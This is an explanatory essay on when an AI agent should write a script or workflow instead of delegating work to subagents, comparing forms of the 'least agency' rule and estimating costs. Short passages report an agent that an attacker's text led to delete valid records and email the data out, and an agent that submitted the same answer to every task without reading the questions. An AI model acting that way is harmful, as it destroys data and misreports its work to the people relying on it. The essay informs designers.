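# When an AI agent should build a simple tool instead of delegating to another agent

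## The ways an AI agent can get a piece of work done

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model sees the result before choosing again. An agent can usually do a job in several ways. It can call an existing program, write a short program of its own, work through the job step by step, or start a second agent and hand the job over. These ways differ mainly in how much a language model decides during the work. People who build agents disagree about whether an agent should always follow the least-agency rule, which is to choose the way that leaves the least to a model's judgement and still does the job well enough.

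Suppose a firm has 800 pages on its website and gives an agent three jobs. Job (a) is to make the date format consistent, since some pages have "3 April 2026" and others "03/04/2026". Job (b) is to write a one-sentence summary of each page. Job (c) is to find and resolve contradictions between pages, such as different lengths for the same guarantee. The agent that receives the firm's request is the main agent, and it may do all three jobs itself or pass parts of them on.

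### One loop from instruction to result

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open files or run programs, so the software around it, called the harness, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs, such as the command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt to the model again. The cycle stops when a reply contains no tool call. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same process in Copilot, another coding agent, where each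 pass is one call to the model that includes the full history.

A worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* starts from the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Claude, Anthropic's model, first has the harness run the project's tests, and three fail. It then reads the faulty file and the test file. In the third step it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth reply is a plain sentence telling the user that the tests pass, and the loop ends. Claude decided on these steps during the run instead of following a preset order. If the first test run had shown a missing library, the second step would have been different.

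Everything in such a run accumulates in the context window, the text a model can process at one time. The window is measured in tokens (fragments of words), and Bolin notes that the model's own output counts towards the limit. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request and fill the window. The harness then compacts the history by replacing older parts with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost. An agent that opened all 800 pages itself would add all their text to its window. What each method returns to the main agent therefore matters a good deal when choosing between them.

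The harness also enforces permissions. It can allow a tool call, require a person's approval first, or block the call. If it blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

### From a fixed tool to a team of agents

Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, the guide to a software library for building agents, measures agency by how much a model's output influences the course of a program. At the lowest level, the output has no influence. At higher levels, it determines which of two branches to take, then which function to run, then whether a loop continues. At the highest level, one agentic process can start another. Similarly, a means of doing work has a higher degree of agency when a model decides more of what happens during a run and less is fixed beforehand. The main agent's choice of means is always a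 model's decision, so only what happens after that choice counts.

The fixed tool ranks lowest. It is an existing program or function whose behaviour its makers settled in advance, such as a search tool that lists every line matching a pattern. The main agent picks the tool and fills in the pattern, and the tool then runs without any further decisions by a model. The output goes directly into the main agent's context window, which can be a lot of text if the pattern appears on 800 pages.

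A script is a short program that the agent writes, with all its steps set before it runs. The model uses its judgement while writing the script, which then applies the same rules to page 800 as to page 1. The main agent gets back only what the script prints, such as a count of changed pages and a list of those it skipped, so it doesn't have to read most of the pages.

A workflow is a program that fixes the order of the steps and calls a model only at set points. In December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, which direct their own process and tool use. For the website, a workflow could go through the pages in order, send each one to a model for a one-sentence reply, and save the replies in a file. The model writes each sentence, but the program controls which page comes next and when to stop. The main agent gets the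 finished file, or just a notice that it exists.

The agent can also do the work itself, step by step, as with the failing tests. The model decides at every turn what to read, what to change and whether the job is done. Every page it opens and every edit it makes is already in the main agent's context window, so no result has to be sent back. A skill can guide this work. Skills are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads into its own context when needed. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a skill as a folder that can also hold templates and sample outputs, so the firm might keep one on how its summaries should read. The skill narrows the model's choices, but the model still decides at each turn how to apply it. If the skill includes a script for part of the job, that part counts as running a script.

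An agent can give work to a subagent, a separate agent that it starts with its own instructions, context window and tools. Delegation means giving the subagent a piece of work together with the choice of how to do it. A handoff is a message that passes work or results from one agent to another. The blogger Willison (2026) noted that coding agents now widely support subagents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent writes a task message, the harness starts a fresh loop from it, and the main agent receives the subagent's last message as if it were the output of a tool. A new subagent sees none of the earlier conversation, so Anthropic advises including any file paths, error messages and decisions it needs in the task message.

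Giving a subagent a narrow set of tools limits what it can do. Explore, a built-in subagent described in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, can search and read files but has no tools for writing or editing them. Its model decides where to look, when to stop and what to report. The main agent receives the report but not the files it is based on.

A general subagent has most of the main agent's tools, so its model decides what to change as well as what to report. It returns a closing message and leaves a set of changed files. The message is the main agent's only information about the changes unless it inspects the files. Claude Code also has a variant called a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork depends less on a well-written task message but, like a general subagent, chooses its own steps.

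The most complex option is a team whose members start further agents. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main agent by default, and Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate subagent to verify each problem it finds. Codex allows one layer by default, and OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new agents. The model at each layer decides how to divide its share of the work and whether to delegate parts of it. The main agent receives a summary that may itself be based on other summaries.

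Most published experiments on these choices compare one agent with several. They concern the upper part of this order, so their results do not show whether a script would have done as well as a subagent.

### Where the order breaks down

The order has a weak point because a script can start agents. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, Claude writes a script and the harness runs it in the background. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a sample script that looks for missing login checks in a website's code. One agent lists the relevant files, then the script starts another agent for each file, discards the empty results and returns the rest. A run can start up to 1,000 agents, with no more than 16 running at a time by default. The script stores their findings in variables, and only the final answer reaches the main agent's context window. The harness disables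 the clock and the random-number function inside the script so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls.

The sequence is therefore as fixed as in any script, but each agent can choose its own steps. A dynamic workflow belongs near the bottom of the order if we rank by who decides what comes next, though it may well belong above a single general subagent if we rank by how many decisions models make.

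Smaller mixtures are common too. The sequential workflows in Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* run in a predetermined order, but the agent at each stage makes its own decisions and tool calls. A hook is a fixed trigger in the harness that can run a shell command or send a prompt to a model. Codex has an experimental tool, `spawn_agents_on_csv`, that the main agent calls like any other. The agent supplies a table and the tool starts one worker agent for each row, so a single call with an 800-row table can start 800 agents. The tool waits for the whole batch and writes the results to a new table, with an error in any row whose worker never reported.

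A script has less agency than a subagent, but it can keep running for longer and leave more changes behind. A read-only subagent stops once it delivers its report, while a script that an agent schedules to run nightly could keep changing pages for months after the job is over, with no model involved and perhaps no person watching. A subagent's effects can also outlast its turn. In Claude Code, for example, a subagent can leave a command running in the background after its turn ends.

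Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found a similar blurring within them. Their methods of control ran from a fixed pipeline to tree search, in which the program tries many sequences of actions and returns to the ones that score well. Eleven of the 13 combined more than one kind of loop, and the number of tools available to the model ranged from 0 to 37. The sample excludes Claude Code and other closed products, and the study covers how developers build harnesses, not how an agent chooses a means for a job. Still, it is a good reason to apply the order to each part of a job separately. In the search for missing login checks, looping over the files rates low and inspecting each file rates high.

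### The three jobs at first sight

Job (a) looks like work for a script. The agent reads a sample of pages to see which date formats occur, writes a rule for each, and runs the script over all 800. If the firm's publishing software already has a setting for dates, that fixed tool is simpler still. Some dates need judgement because they are ambiguous. For example, 03/04/2026 is 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. The script should leave such dates unchanged and list them for the agent or a person to settle. Starting a subagent to go through the pages one by one would be over-delegation, which is using a subagent where a less agentic method would have worked as well.

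Nobody can write a rule that produces decent summaries, so job (b) needs a model call for every page, but it doesn't need a model to decide the order of the work. A workflow can therefore make 800 model calls, each of which takes the text of one page and returns one sentence. The Codex table tool would also work, with one row per page and a fixed format for the answers, but each worker would be a full agent with its own tools and loop, when the task needs only a single reply.

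Job (c) needs an agent because nobody can list the steps beforehand. Eight hundred pages make 319,600 pairs, most of them about unrelated things, and a model that finds a two-year guarantee on a product page has to work out where else guarantees might come up. The whole site may not fit in one context window, so the job may also need read-only subagents that search and report. If the main agent used none and lost track of the early pages as a result, that would be under-delegation, which means avoiding a subagent where one would have done clearly better.

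Simpler methods can still handle parts of job (c). A workflow could pull every price and guarantee period from the pages into a table, and a script could flag the mismatches. Resolving them is harder to delegate, because the right guarantee period may be in a contract outside the site or known only to a particular person. The main agent or the firm should probably make that decision. Splitting up the reading also makes contradictions easier to miss, because if two conflicting pages go to different subagents, neither sees the conflict, and the main agent can catch it only if both reports happen to mention the guarantee.

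## The rule of using the least agentic means, and the arguments over it

The least-agency rule is easy to follow when a script does a job as well as a subagent would. It gets harder when the subagent would do slightly better work, because the rule can then be read in at least three ways.

Under the mildest reading of the rule, the agent picks the means with the best expected result and considers agency only to break a tie. Under a stronger reading, the agent accepts somewhat worse results in order to use less agentic means. Under the strongest, the agent sets a minimum quality and takes the least agentic means that meets it, no matter how much better another means would do.

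Let Q(m) be the expected quality of the result from a means m, after allowing for money and time, and let A(m) be its degree of agency. If the rule is a tie-breaker, the agent maximises Q(m) and uses A(m) only to choose between equals. If the rule is a penalty on agency, the agent maximises Q(m) − λA(m), where λ is the quality the user would give up for one unit less agency. If the rule is a strict priority, the agent minimises A(m) among the means with Q(m) ≥ b, where b is the lowest acceptable quality. The penalty requires a numerical measure of agency, while the other two versions only require ranking the means from least to most agentic.

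### The three forms on the 800 pages

All three forms of the rule call for a script rather than a subagent for job (a), making the dates consistent, because the script would convert the clear dates just as well.

They can give different answers for job (b), the one-sentence summaries. Suppose the firm tries three methods and has someone judge the results. The figures and units of agency here are invented.

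| Means | Acceptable summaries | Units of agency | Score at two points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that copies each page's first sentence | 72% | 0 | 72 |
| Workflow with one model call per page | 93% | 1 | 91 |
| One subagent per page | 95% | 3 | 89 |

Under the tie-breaker, the firm would use the subagents, because 95 is higher than 93. With a penalty of two percentage points per unit, it would use the workflow. If the firm wants the summaries only for an internal index and sets its minimum at 70%, it would use the script under the strict priority rule.

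The penalty is the least sensitive to its setting in this example, since the workflow wins at any penalty between 1 and 21 points. The strict priority depends heavily on the bar. It picks the workflow at 90% and the subagents at 94%, but nothing qualifies at 96%, so the rule needs a fallback. The tie-breaker depends on what counts as equal. If the firm checks only 50 summaries from each method, the standard errors on the 93% and 95% figures are three to four points. The firm then can't tell the two apart, so the tie-breaker picks the workflow instead of the subagents.

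A strict priority for less agency can also select an option that no fixed penalty per unit of agency would select. Suppose the firm tests job (c), finding contradictions, by planting 40 of them. A workflow that pulls prices and guarantee periods into a table finds 22 (55%), the main agent alone finds 26 (65%), and the main agent with read-only subagents finds 34 (85%). These options count as one, two and three units of agency. With a bar of 60%, the strict priority selects the main agent alone, because it is the least agentic option that meets the bar. No penalty would give that result, because the main agent alone beats the workflow only if the penalty is below 10 percentage points per unit, and beats the version with subagents only if the penalty is above 20.

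In ordinary use, the contradictions haven't been planted, so nobody knows how many there are or whether a method has met the required standard. The strict priority is therefore hardest to apply to work that needs judgement, where a wrong choice also does the most harm.

### Where the rule comes from

The oldest source of the rule is the principle of least privilege in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it reduces the interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely. They also noted that if someone does misuse a privilege, investigators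 have fewer programs to audit.

Saltzer and Schroeder added that their principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings", although the wording here resembles a strict priority, with "complete the job" as the standard. A design that violates a principle needs a careful review, which may find that the trouble is unimportant. Applied to agents, this would mean that using a subagent requires justification but is not forbidden.

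Economy of mechanism, another of their eight principles, is arguably closer to the least-agency rule. It means keeping protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible. Ordinary use doesn't reveal unwanted paths into a system, so someone has to inspect the software line by line, which is practical only if the software is small. A short script is easier to inspect this way than an agent, whose steps don't exist until it takes them.

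*Minimal Oversight* (2026) treats least privilege as an optimisation problem, minimising the total cost of oversight subject to a quality requirement. This has the same structure as the strict priority. The resulting policy can be computed from a system's own logs. However, the model assumes that each outcome is either right or wrong and that the system's parts err independently once their conditions are known. Neither assumption suits a search for contradictions, where one missed page can spoil several later judgements.

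Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, come closer to addressing the choice of means. They observe that an agent writes its own plan, so the permissions it needs depend on the plan it picks. For example, an agent could draft a report locally from approved records or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Even permissions that exactly fit the outside plan can be excessive, because the local plan doesn't require disclosing anything. They conclude that designers should compare adequate plans by the authority each one needs before trimming the permissions of the chosen plan. This rule also sets a strict priority among adequate plans, but it ranks them by their effects on the world rather than by how much a model decides.

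The phrase "least agency" comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose lists of software risks are widely used. In December, OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, a peer-reviewed list of the most critical security risks in systems that plan and act. Two accounts of its principle differ. The security company ThreatLocker says least agency means avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. This is close to the tie-breaker, since a subagent that does even slightly better work adds value. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes least agency as granting agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks, which is closer to the strict priority.

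Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), which draws on engineering practice rather than security, tells developers to find the simplest solution possible and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. For many applications, a single well-prepared model call is enough. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns of higher costs and compounding errors. Like a tie-breaker, this advice favors the simpler option by default, but it also asks developers to weigh better performance against cost and delay, without counting agency itself as a separate drawback.

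Simplicity and low agency can also conflict. Anthropic notes that an agent is often straightforward to build. A workflow that sorts pages by type, sends each type to a different prompt and takes a vote among several replies needs much more code but leaves less to a model's judgement.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks. One option, simpler than even a fixed tool, is to reduce or eliminate low-value processes, which may carry less risk than using an agent. The firm could check whether anyone will read the 800 summaries before comparing ways to write them.

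These sources offer reasons and experience, but no measured comparison of scripts with subagents. Anthropic drew on its work with dozens of teams, and Wei and Xiong specify their model but don't measure it in use. The sources are also written mainly for people who design systems in advance. A developer can test three designs for a week, but an agent in the middle of a job has to guess how well each would do.

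### Limits on access and limits on decisions

Least privilege limits what an agent may read, change or spend, whereas the least-agency rule limits what a model decides while the work runs. A system can be tightly limited in one respect and free in the other. A read-only subagent has little access but makes many decisions. A script running under an administrator's account leaves no decisions to a model, but it could still delete the website.

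Wei and Xiong's over-grant index compares C, the set of authorised effects, with E, the smallest set of effects that any adequate plan needs. The index is the number of effects in C but not in E, divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. Suppose all 800 pages need a date changed, so the job needs 800 reads and 800 edits, and the firm also grants permission to delete every page. C then contains 2,400 effects and E contains 1,600, so the index is 800/2,400, or one third. The index is the same whether a script or a subagent holds the permissions.

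Limiting an agent's access does not prevent every attack. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agent security, describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker uses text to convince the agent that valid records are old. The agent deletes them, then sends out the summary and the affected data with email tools it has permission to use. Every step is within policy. A script that deletes records older than a fixed date would not be affected by the attacker's text, though it would still delete the wrong records if someone had entered the wrong date.

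The word "autonomy" is confusing in this area because it has several meanings. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes excessive agency to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. It uses "excessive autonomy" to mean that a system doesn't independently verify and approve high-impact actions, such as when it deletes a user's documents without asking. A confirmation step fixes that, even if a model still chooses every other step.

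In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) treats an agent's effective autonomy as including the actions of other agents it can influence. He treats a channel between two agents as open in both directions, because a report can influence the agent that asked for it. For example, a read-only subagent can't change a page on the site, but its false report could lead a main agent with edit permission to do so. Parisel counts this link once the span between the two agents' permitted actions, weighted by how sensitive those actions are, reaches a threshold that the security team sets. The access an agent can gain through other agents is a further reason to avoid needless delegation.

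Delegation also complicates ordinary permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to delegation, among other levels, so that a subagent gets only the authority its part of the job requires. But limits on each agent don't enforce a limit on the whole job. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents allowed one purchase each can make two. A main agent that delegates must therefore narrow the subagent's access and divide any overall limits among the agents.

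Permissions that are too tight can keep an agent from finishing its task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the dilemma that broad permissions help the agent finish but also give it authority it doesn't need, which an attacker's instructions could exploit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for permissions that change with the current task, with explicit approval for any increase. The choice of means may need the same flexibility, since an agent can discover halfway through a script that the pages it is processing are less regular than its sample suggested.

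### Tool AI and agent AI

An older dispute was over whether advanced AI should be an agent at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which worried about powerful AI pursuing goals of its own. He thought such AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. On his account, a tool and an agent may both calculate which action best serves some aim, but the tool shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action.

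The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would lose out to agents. In his view, competition favours agents because a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than one that acts. He also argued that a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and where to spend its computing time will learn more than one that passively receives its inputs. If so, taking away the power to act also makes the system less intelligent.

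In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler expected general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, rather than from a single agent with long-term goals. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep growing to cover new tasks. Some services might act as agents within their tasks, but the collection as a whole would not need to be an agent.

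*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories to explain data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both represent uncertainty explicitly. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm.

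Drexler's picture applies best to an agent choosing its means. When the main agent writes a date-conversion script, it acts as a small service that produces another, narrower service. Karnofsky's applies less well than the word "tool" suggests, because his safeguard was the person between the calculation and the action, and an agent that writes a script and runs it at once has removed that person. A model call in a workflow has a similar role to a question put to Scientist AI, but an ordinary model answers it.

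Gwern's economic argument favours a script for job (a), while his argument about ability favours an agent for job (c). The tool he describes is slow because it waits for a person, but a script runs without one and, once written, can edit 800 pages faster and more cheaply than a model that reads each one. For job (c), a system that can follow a suspicious guarantee from page to page will find contradictions that a fixed search misses.

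The largest difference is that the older dispute was about the goals of the whole system. Under the least-agency rule, the main agent is still an agent whether it builds a tool or delegates. The rule can reduce the number of places where a model might go wrong during the work, but it can't improve the main agent's aims. A main agent with bad aims could write them into a script, which would carry them out reliably.

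### Lost quality and better models

The most obvious objection to the rule is that it lowers quality on work that needs judgement. A workflow that compares guarantee periods won't detect that one page offers free returns while another says customers must pay the postage. These losses are also easy to miss, because a script that copies first sentences produces 800 tidy lines whether or not they summarise anything.

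Defenders of the tie-breaker can answer that it never lowers expected quality, but this is true only if the agent's estimates are sound, and an agent that habitually writes scripts may overrate how well they work. A better answer is to switch to a more agentic means when a result fails a check. This works for the summaries, because someone can read a sample of 50, but it works poorly for the contradictions, because a thorough check takes nearly as much work as the job itself.

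It therefore seems sensible to keep the strict priority for work where the agent can test whether its result is good enough. Elsewhere it is safer to use the rule as a tie-breaker or to apply a modest penalty to more agentic options. The main argument for any penalty is that people can inspect and stop a script more easily than an agent, and the strength of that argument depends on what is at stake. Whichever form a firm adopts, it should count cases of under-delegation as well as over-delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes the equivalent point about permissions, where a good mechanism has to stop attacks while keeping false denials, delay and the burden on users low. Under-delegation is the counterpart of a false denial.

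Another objection is that better models make hand-built structure obsolete. Its best-known source is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He used the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision to argue that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge of the problem. On this view, a workflow designed around today's model will limit next year's model.

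The objection is strong against workflows that developers write once and leave in place for years. It is much weaker against a script that an agent writes for one job and then discards, because a better model will write a better script. It also barely applies to job (a). If the script already converts every clear date correctly, a better model can't improve on it for those dates.

The same objection applies to hand-built teams of agents. A developer who sets up a planner, a researcher and a reviewer has guessed how the work should be divided, and a stronger model may do better without the division. Sutton's argument thus supports giving a capable model fewer fixed arrangements of any kind, but it doesn't support choosing subagents over scripts as such.

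Better models would affect the three forms of the rule differently. Suppose a new model raises the share of acceptable summaries from 93% to 98% for the workflow and from 95% to 99% for the subagents. The firm would still choose the subagents under the tie-breaker and the workflow under a penalty of two points per unit, so its summaries would improve in both cases. Under a strict priority with the bar still at 70%, it would keep getting copied first sentences as summaries.

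## How an agent builds a tool and when the effort pays

When an agent writes a script to process many pages, it does most of its work before the first page is finished. It has to study the material, write the code and test it, but each page after that takes almost no extra work. A subagent needs only a task message to start, but page 800 takes it about as much work as page 1. To judge which option takes less work overall, the agent has to estimate how many pages the script will handle and how many of those it will get right.

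### Building the date script step by step

For job (a), making the date format consistent, the agent first has to find which formats repeat. Searching every page for anything that looks like a date, and listing one example of each format with a count, is safer than reading a sample of pages. If 8 of the 800 pages use a rare format such as "3.iv.26", a random sample of 20 pages misses all eight about 82% of the time.

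An agent can also treat items as alike when they aren't. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 1,284 tasks from a simulated year at university. In four of the six runs with one type of agent, the agent wrote a loop that fetched each remaining task and submitted the same letter for every answer, without reading the questions. It did this partly because it had lost the instruction to solve the tasks one at a time after delegating many times. A test of the code would have found nothing wrong, because the loop did what its code specified.

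The agent then writes the code, with one rule for each format. Many errors come from guesses about material the agent hasn't handled yet. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, measured this on tasks that come with skills by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each skill into programs before it attempted the task. A program failed visibly on 32 of 84 tasks. On 10 others, a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error, and nine of those tasks scored zero. Writing the programs and running them once took 1.24 times as many tokens per task as following the skill directly.

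The results were much better when the model wrote the programs from a record of one completed run. Later runs of the same request used 81% fewer tokens, with comparable scores. For the firm, this suggests converting a few pages step by step before writing any code. In *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, the programmer Ronacher (2025) describes working in this order. He had Claude debug a crashing program interactively, which took about 45 seconds and seven tool calls, and then asked it to save the session as a script. The script repeated the session in one call and less than five seconds, and he could run it without an agent.

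The agent then tests the script on a few pages. A badly chosen test can pass even if the script is wrong. For example, a page dated 05/05/2026 gives the right answer whether the script reads the day or the month first. The tests can also repeat the agent's misunderstanding, because the model that wrote the rule also decides what the right answer is. Ni and colleagues replay each new set of programs in a fresh copy of the task and send any failures back to the model for repair. If three attempts fail, the system uses written instructions instead. A replay like this catches programs that crash, but not errors on inputs that were absent from the recorded run. On the website, the script might find a link whose address contains "/03/04/2026/", change it like any other date, and break the link.

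When the tests pass, the agent runs the script on all 800 pages, preferably on a copy first. The run may stop halfway, perhaps because of a time limit. If the script ignores dates that are already in the right format, the agent can simply start it again. A script that adds a line to every page is riskier, because a second run would add the line again to the pages already finished.

To check the output, the agent can first confirm that the pages changed, the pages that needed no change and the pages listed for a decision add up to 800. It can then read a few changes for each format. This usually reveals more than reading the same number of pages at random, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake wherever it applies.

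Finally, the agent can save the script for later use, along with a description, a list of its inputs and the test pages. A saved script needs upkeep because the firm may change its page layout, and the script may then run without an error but find no dates to convert. The agent should therefore rerun the tests before each use.

### From tool makers to agents that write code

Research on language models that write their own reusable tools dates from 2023. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divided the work between an expensive model, GPT-4, and a cheap one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 wrote a general function from three solved examples of a problem, turned three more examples into tests, and packaged the function with sample calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the tool on 240 new problems. A call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo,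 but GPT-4 had to make the tool only once for each type of problem.

The tool raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy at scheduling meetings from 18.9% to 100%. But a strong model can do slightly better without a tool. On a logic puzzle about the order of five objects, GPT-4 scored 88.8% by reasoning in words and 86.6% with a tool.

Making the tools was less reliable than using them. GPT-4 produced a valid tool for the logic puzzle in three of five attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed all five, and it failed on hard problems mainly because its functions worked only on the sample problems. Error messages helped a model correct its mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. Models have since largely overcome this last weakness. In Ronacher's session, for instance, Claude misused a function, read the error message and corrected the call in its next step.

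Two other systems from this period moved agents towards writing code. Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft, acquired new skills in the form of programs. A CodeAct (2024) agent normally acts by writing code. Each action is a piece of code that can call several tools, and the model sees the output before it writes the next piece, so the agent still chooses its steps during the run.

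Commercial products took up this idea in 2025. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. When an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one system to another by calling MCP tools one at a time, the text passes through the model twice, which may add 50,000 tokens. The agent can instead write code that sends the transcript directly from one system to the other.

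Anthropic gives an example in which this approach cuts token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. Most of that saving comes from loading only the tool descriptions the agent needs, instead of all of them at the start. The date script would save tokens by replacing a model's judgement with code, so the figure is a poor guide to how much it would save.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives a more relevant figure for programmatic tool calling, in which Claude writes a script that calls the tools and returns only the final output. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. In one example, Claude has to find which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. Calling the tools one at a time would put more than 2,000 expense items into the context window, while the script returns only the two or three names. Anthropic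 advises against the method for single calls, quick lookups and tasks where the model should reason about all the intermediate results. Job (c), finding contradictions, is largely a task of that last kind.

An independent comparison found similar token savings but weaker gains in quality. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave the same models different sets of tools for simulated office work. On one set of 174 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 used 57% fewer tokens with programmatic calling than with single calls, and its score rose from 44.9% to 52.9%. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens, but its score did not improve. Both models did far better with a plain command line, where they could write any code they liked, than with programmatic calling, where they could only combine a fixed list of tools. Opus 4.8 scored 69.4% with the command line.

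These comparisons all concern how one agent does its own work. They show that code can replace many model calls, but not how a script compares with a subagent.

### The break-even point

Let B be the effort of building a script, r the effort of running it on one item, and a the effort of having an agent handle that item. For N items, the script takes B + rN and the agent takes aN. If r is less than a, the script takes less effort when N is greater than B/(a − r). Otherwise, it never saves effort. Ni and colleagues use the same condition, with effort measured in tokens.

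Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of its strongest models, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a subagent reads 6,000 tokens and writes 500 to convert the dates on one page. Reading costs $0.048 and writing costs $0.020, for a total of $0.068 per page, or $54.40 for all 800 pages.

Suppose also that the agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 5,000 while it builds and tests the script. The reading costs $0.48 and the writing $0.20, for a total of $0.68. Running the script costs almost nothing, so r is close to zero and the script breaks even at 0.68/0.068 = 10 pages.

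If a person reviews the code for 15 minutes at $60 an hour, that adds $15 to the building cost and raises the break-even point to 231 pages. The script would still save about $39 on this website, but it would lose money on a site with 200 pages.

If a person spends ten seconds checking each page that a subagent edits, delegating costs about $0.17 more per page. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result.

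| Assumptions | Building cost | Agent's cost per page | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $0.68 | $0.068 | 10 pages |
| $15 review of the script | $15.68 | $0.068 | 231 pages |
| The same review, and ten seconds of checking for each page edited by an agent | $15.68 | $0.235 | 67 pages |
| The same review of the script only, with two thirds of the subagent's input at the cached price | $15.68 | $0.037 | 427 pages |
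| The same review of the script only, with all model prices a tenth as high | $15.07 | $0.0068 | 2,216 pages |

The fourth row uses Anthropic's discounted price of $0.20 per million tokens for input that it has recently processed and stored, such as instructions that every subagent receives. The last row assumes cheaper models. Without human review, the break-even point stays at 10 pages, because the script and the subagents become cheaper together. With review, the person's time costs the same but the possible saving shrinks. Cheaper models therefore weaken the financial case for a reviewed script, and the firm would need another reason to prefer it, such as being able to inspect the rule before it runs.

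The script will also leave some pages for an agent or a person to handle. If an agent handles a share f of the items at the usual a per item, the break-even point becomes B/((1 − f)a − r). When 5% of the pages have ambiguous dates, an unreviewed script breaks even at 11 pages instead of 10. Even if it leaves half the pages to an agent, it breaks even at 20. Failures that the script detects therefore do little harm. The formula leaves out undetected errors, whose harm depends on how a wrong date affects the firm's customers.

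Upkeep can matter more. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) compares an agent that reads a web page at every step of every run with a system that calls a model once and then replays the resulting program. The agent's cost grows with the number of runs, while the program's model cost stays constant for as long as the program keeps working. If the firm publishes 20 new pages a month and uses the date script to tidy them, a script that needed a $15 review takes 12 months to pay for itself. If the firm also changes its page layout every six months, and each change requires a new script and a new review, no script lasts long enough to recover the cost of its review.

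Measured break-even points vary widely. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, writing programs from a completed run broke even after 1.1 further uses with Sonnet 4.6 and 1.5 with Opus 4.8. Each use was a whole task that normally took about 14 model calls, so it saved far more than a date-conversion tool would save on one page. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares using programs to check whether a web agent has done its job with asking a model to judge each time. The programs typically broke even after 10 to 12 checks, depending on the model, with a range from 2 to 36.

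At the other extreme, *AgentPRO* (2026) describes a system that collects detailed measurements of an agent's workflow and uses them to reduce the workflow's token use. The measurements took about 35 million tokens and each later run saved about 76,000, so the break-even point was about 462 runs. That much effort makes sense for a company that runs the same workflow every day, but not for an agent in the middle of one job.

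Speed can justify a script even when it saves little money. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's tool calls once and replays them. A three-step weather query took 7.82 seconds on average with a model and 0.90 seconds as a replay.

### One model call per page

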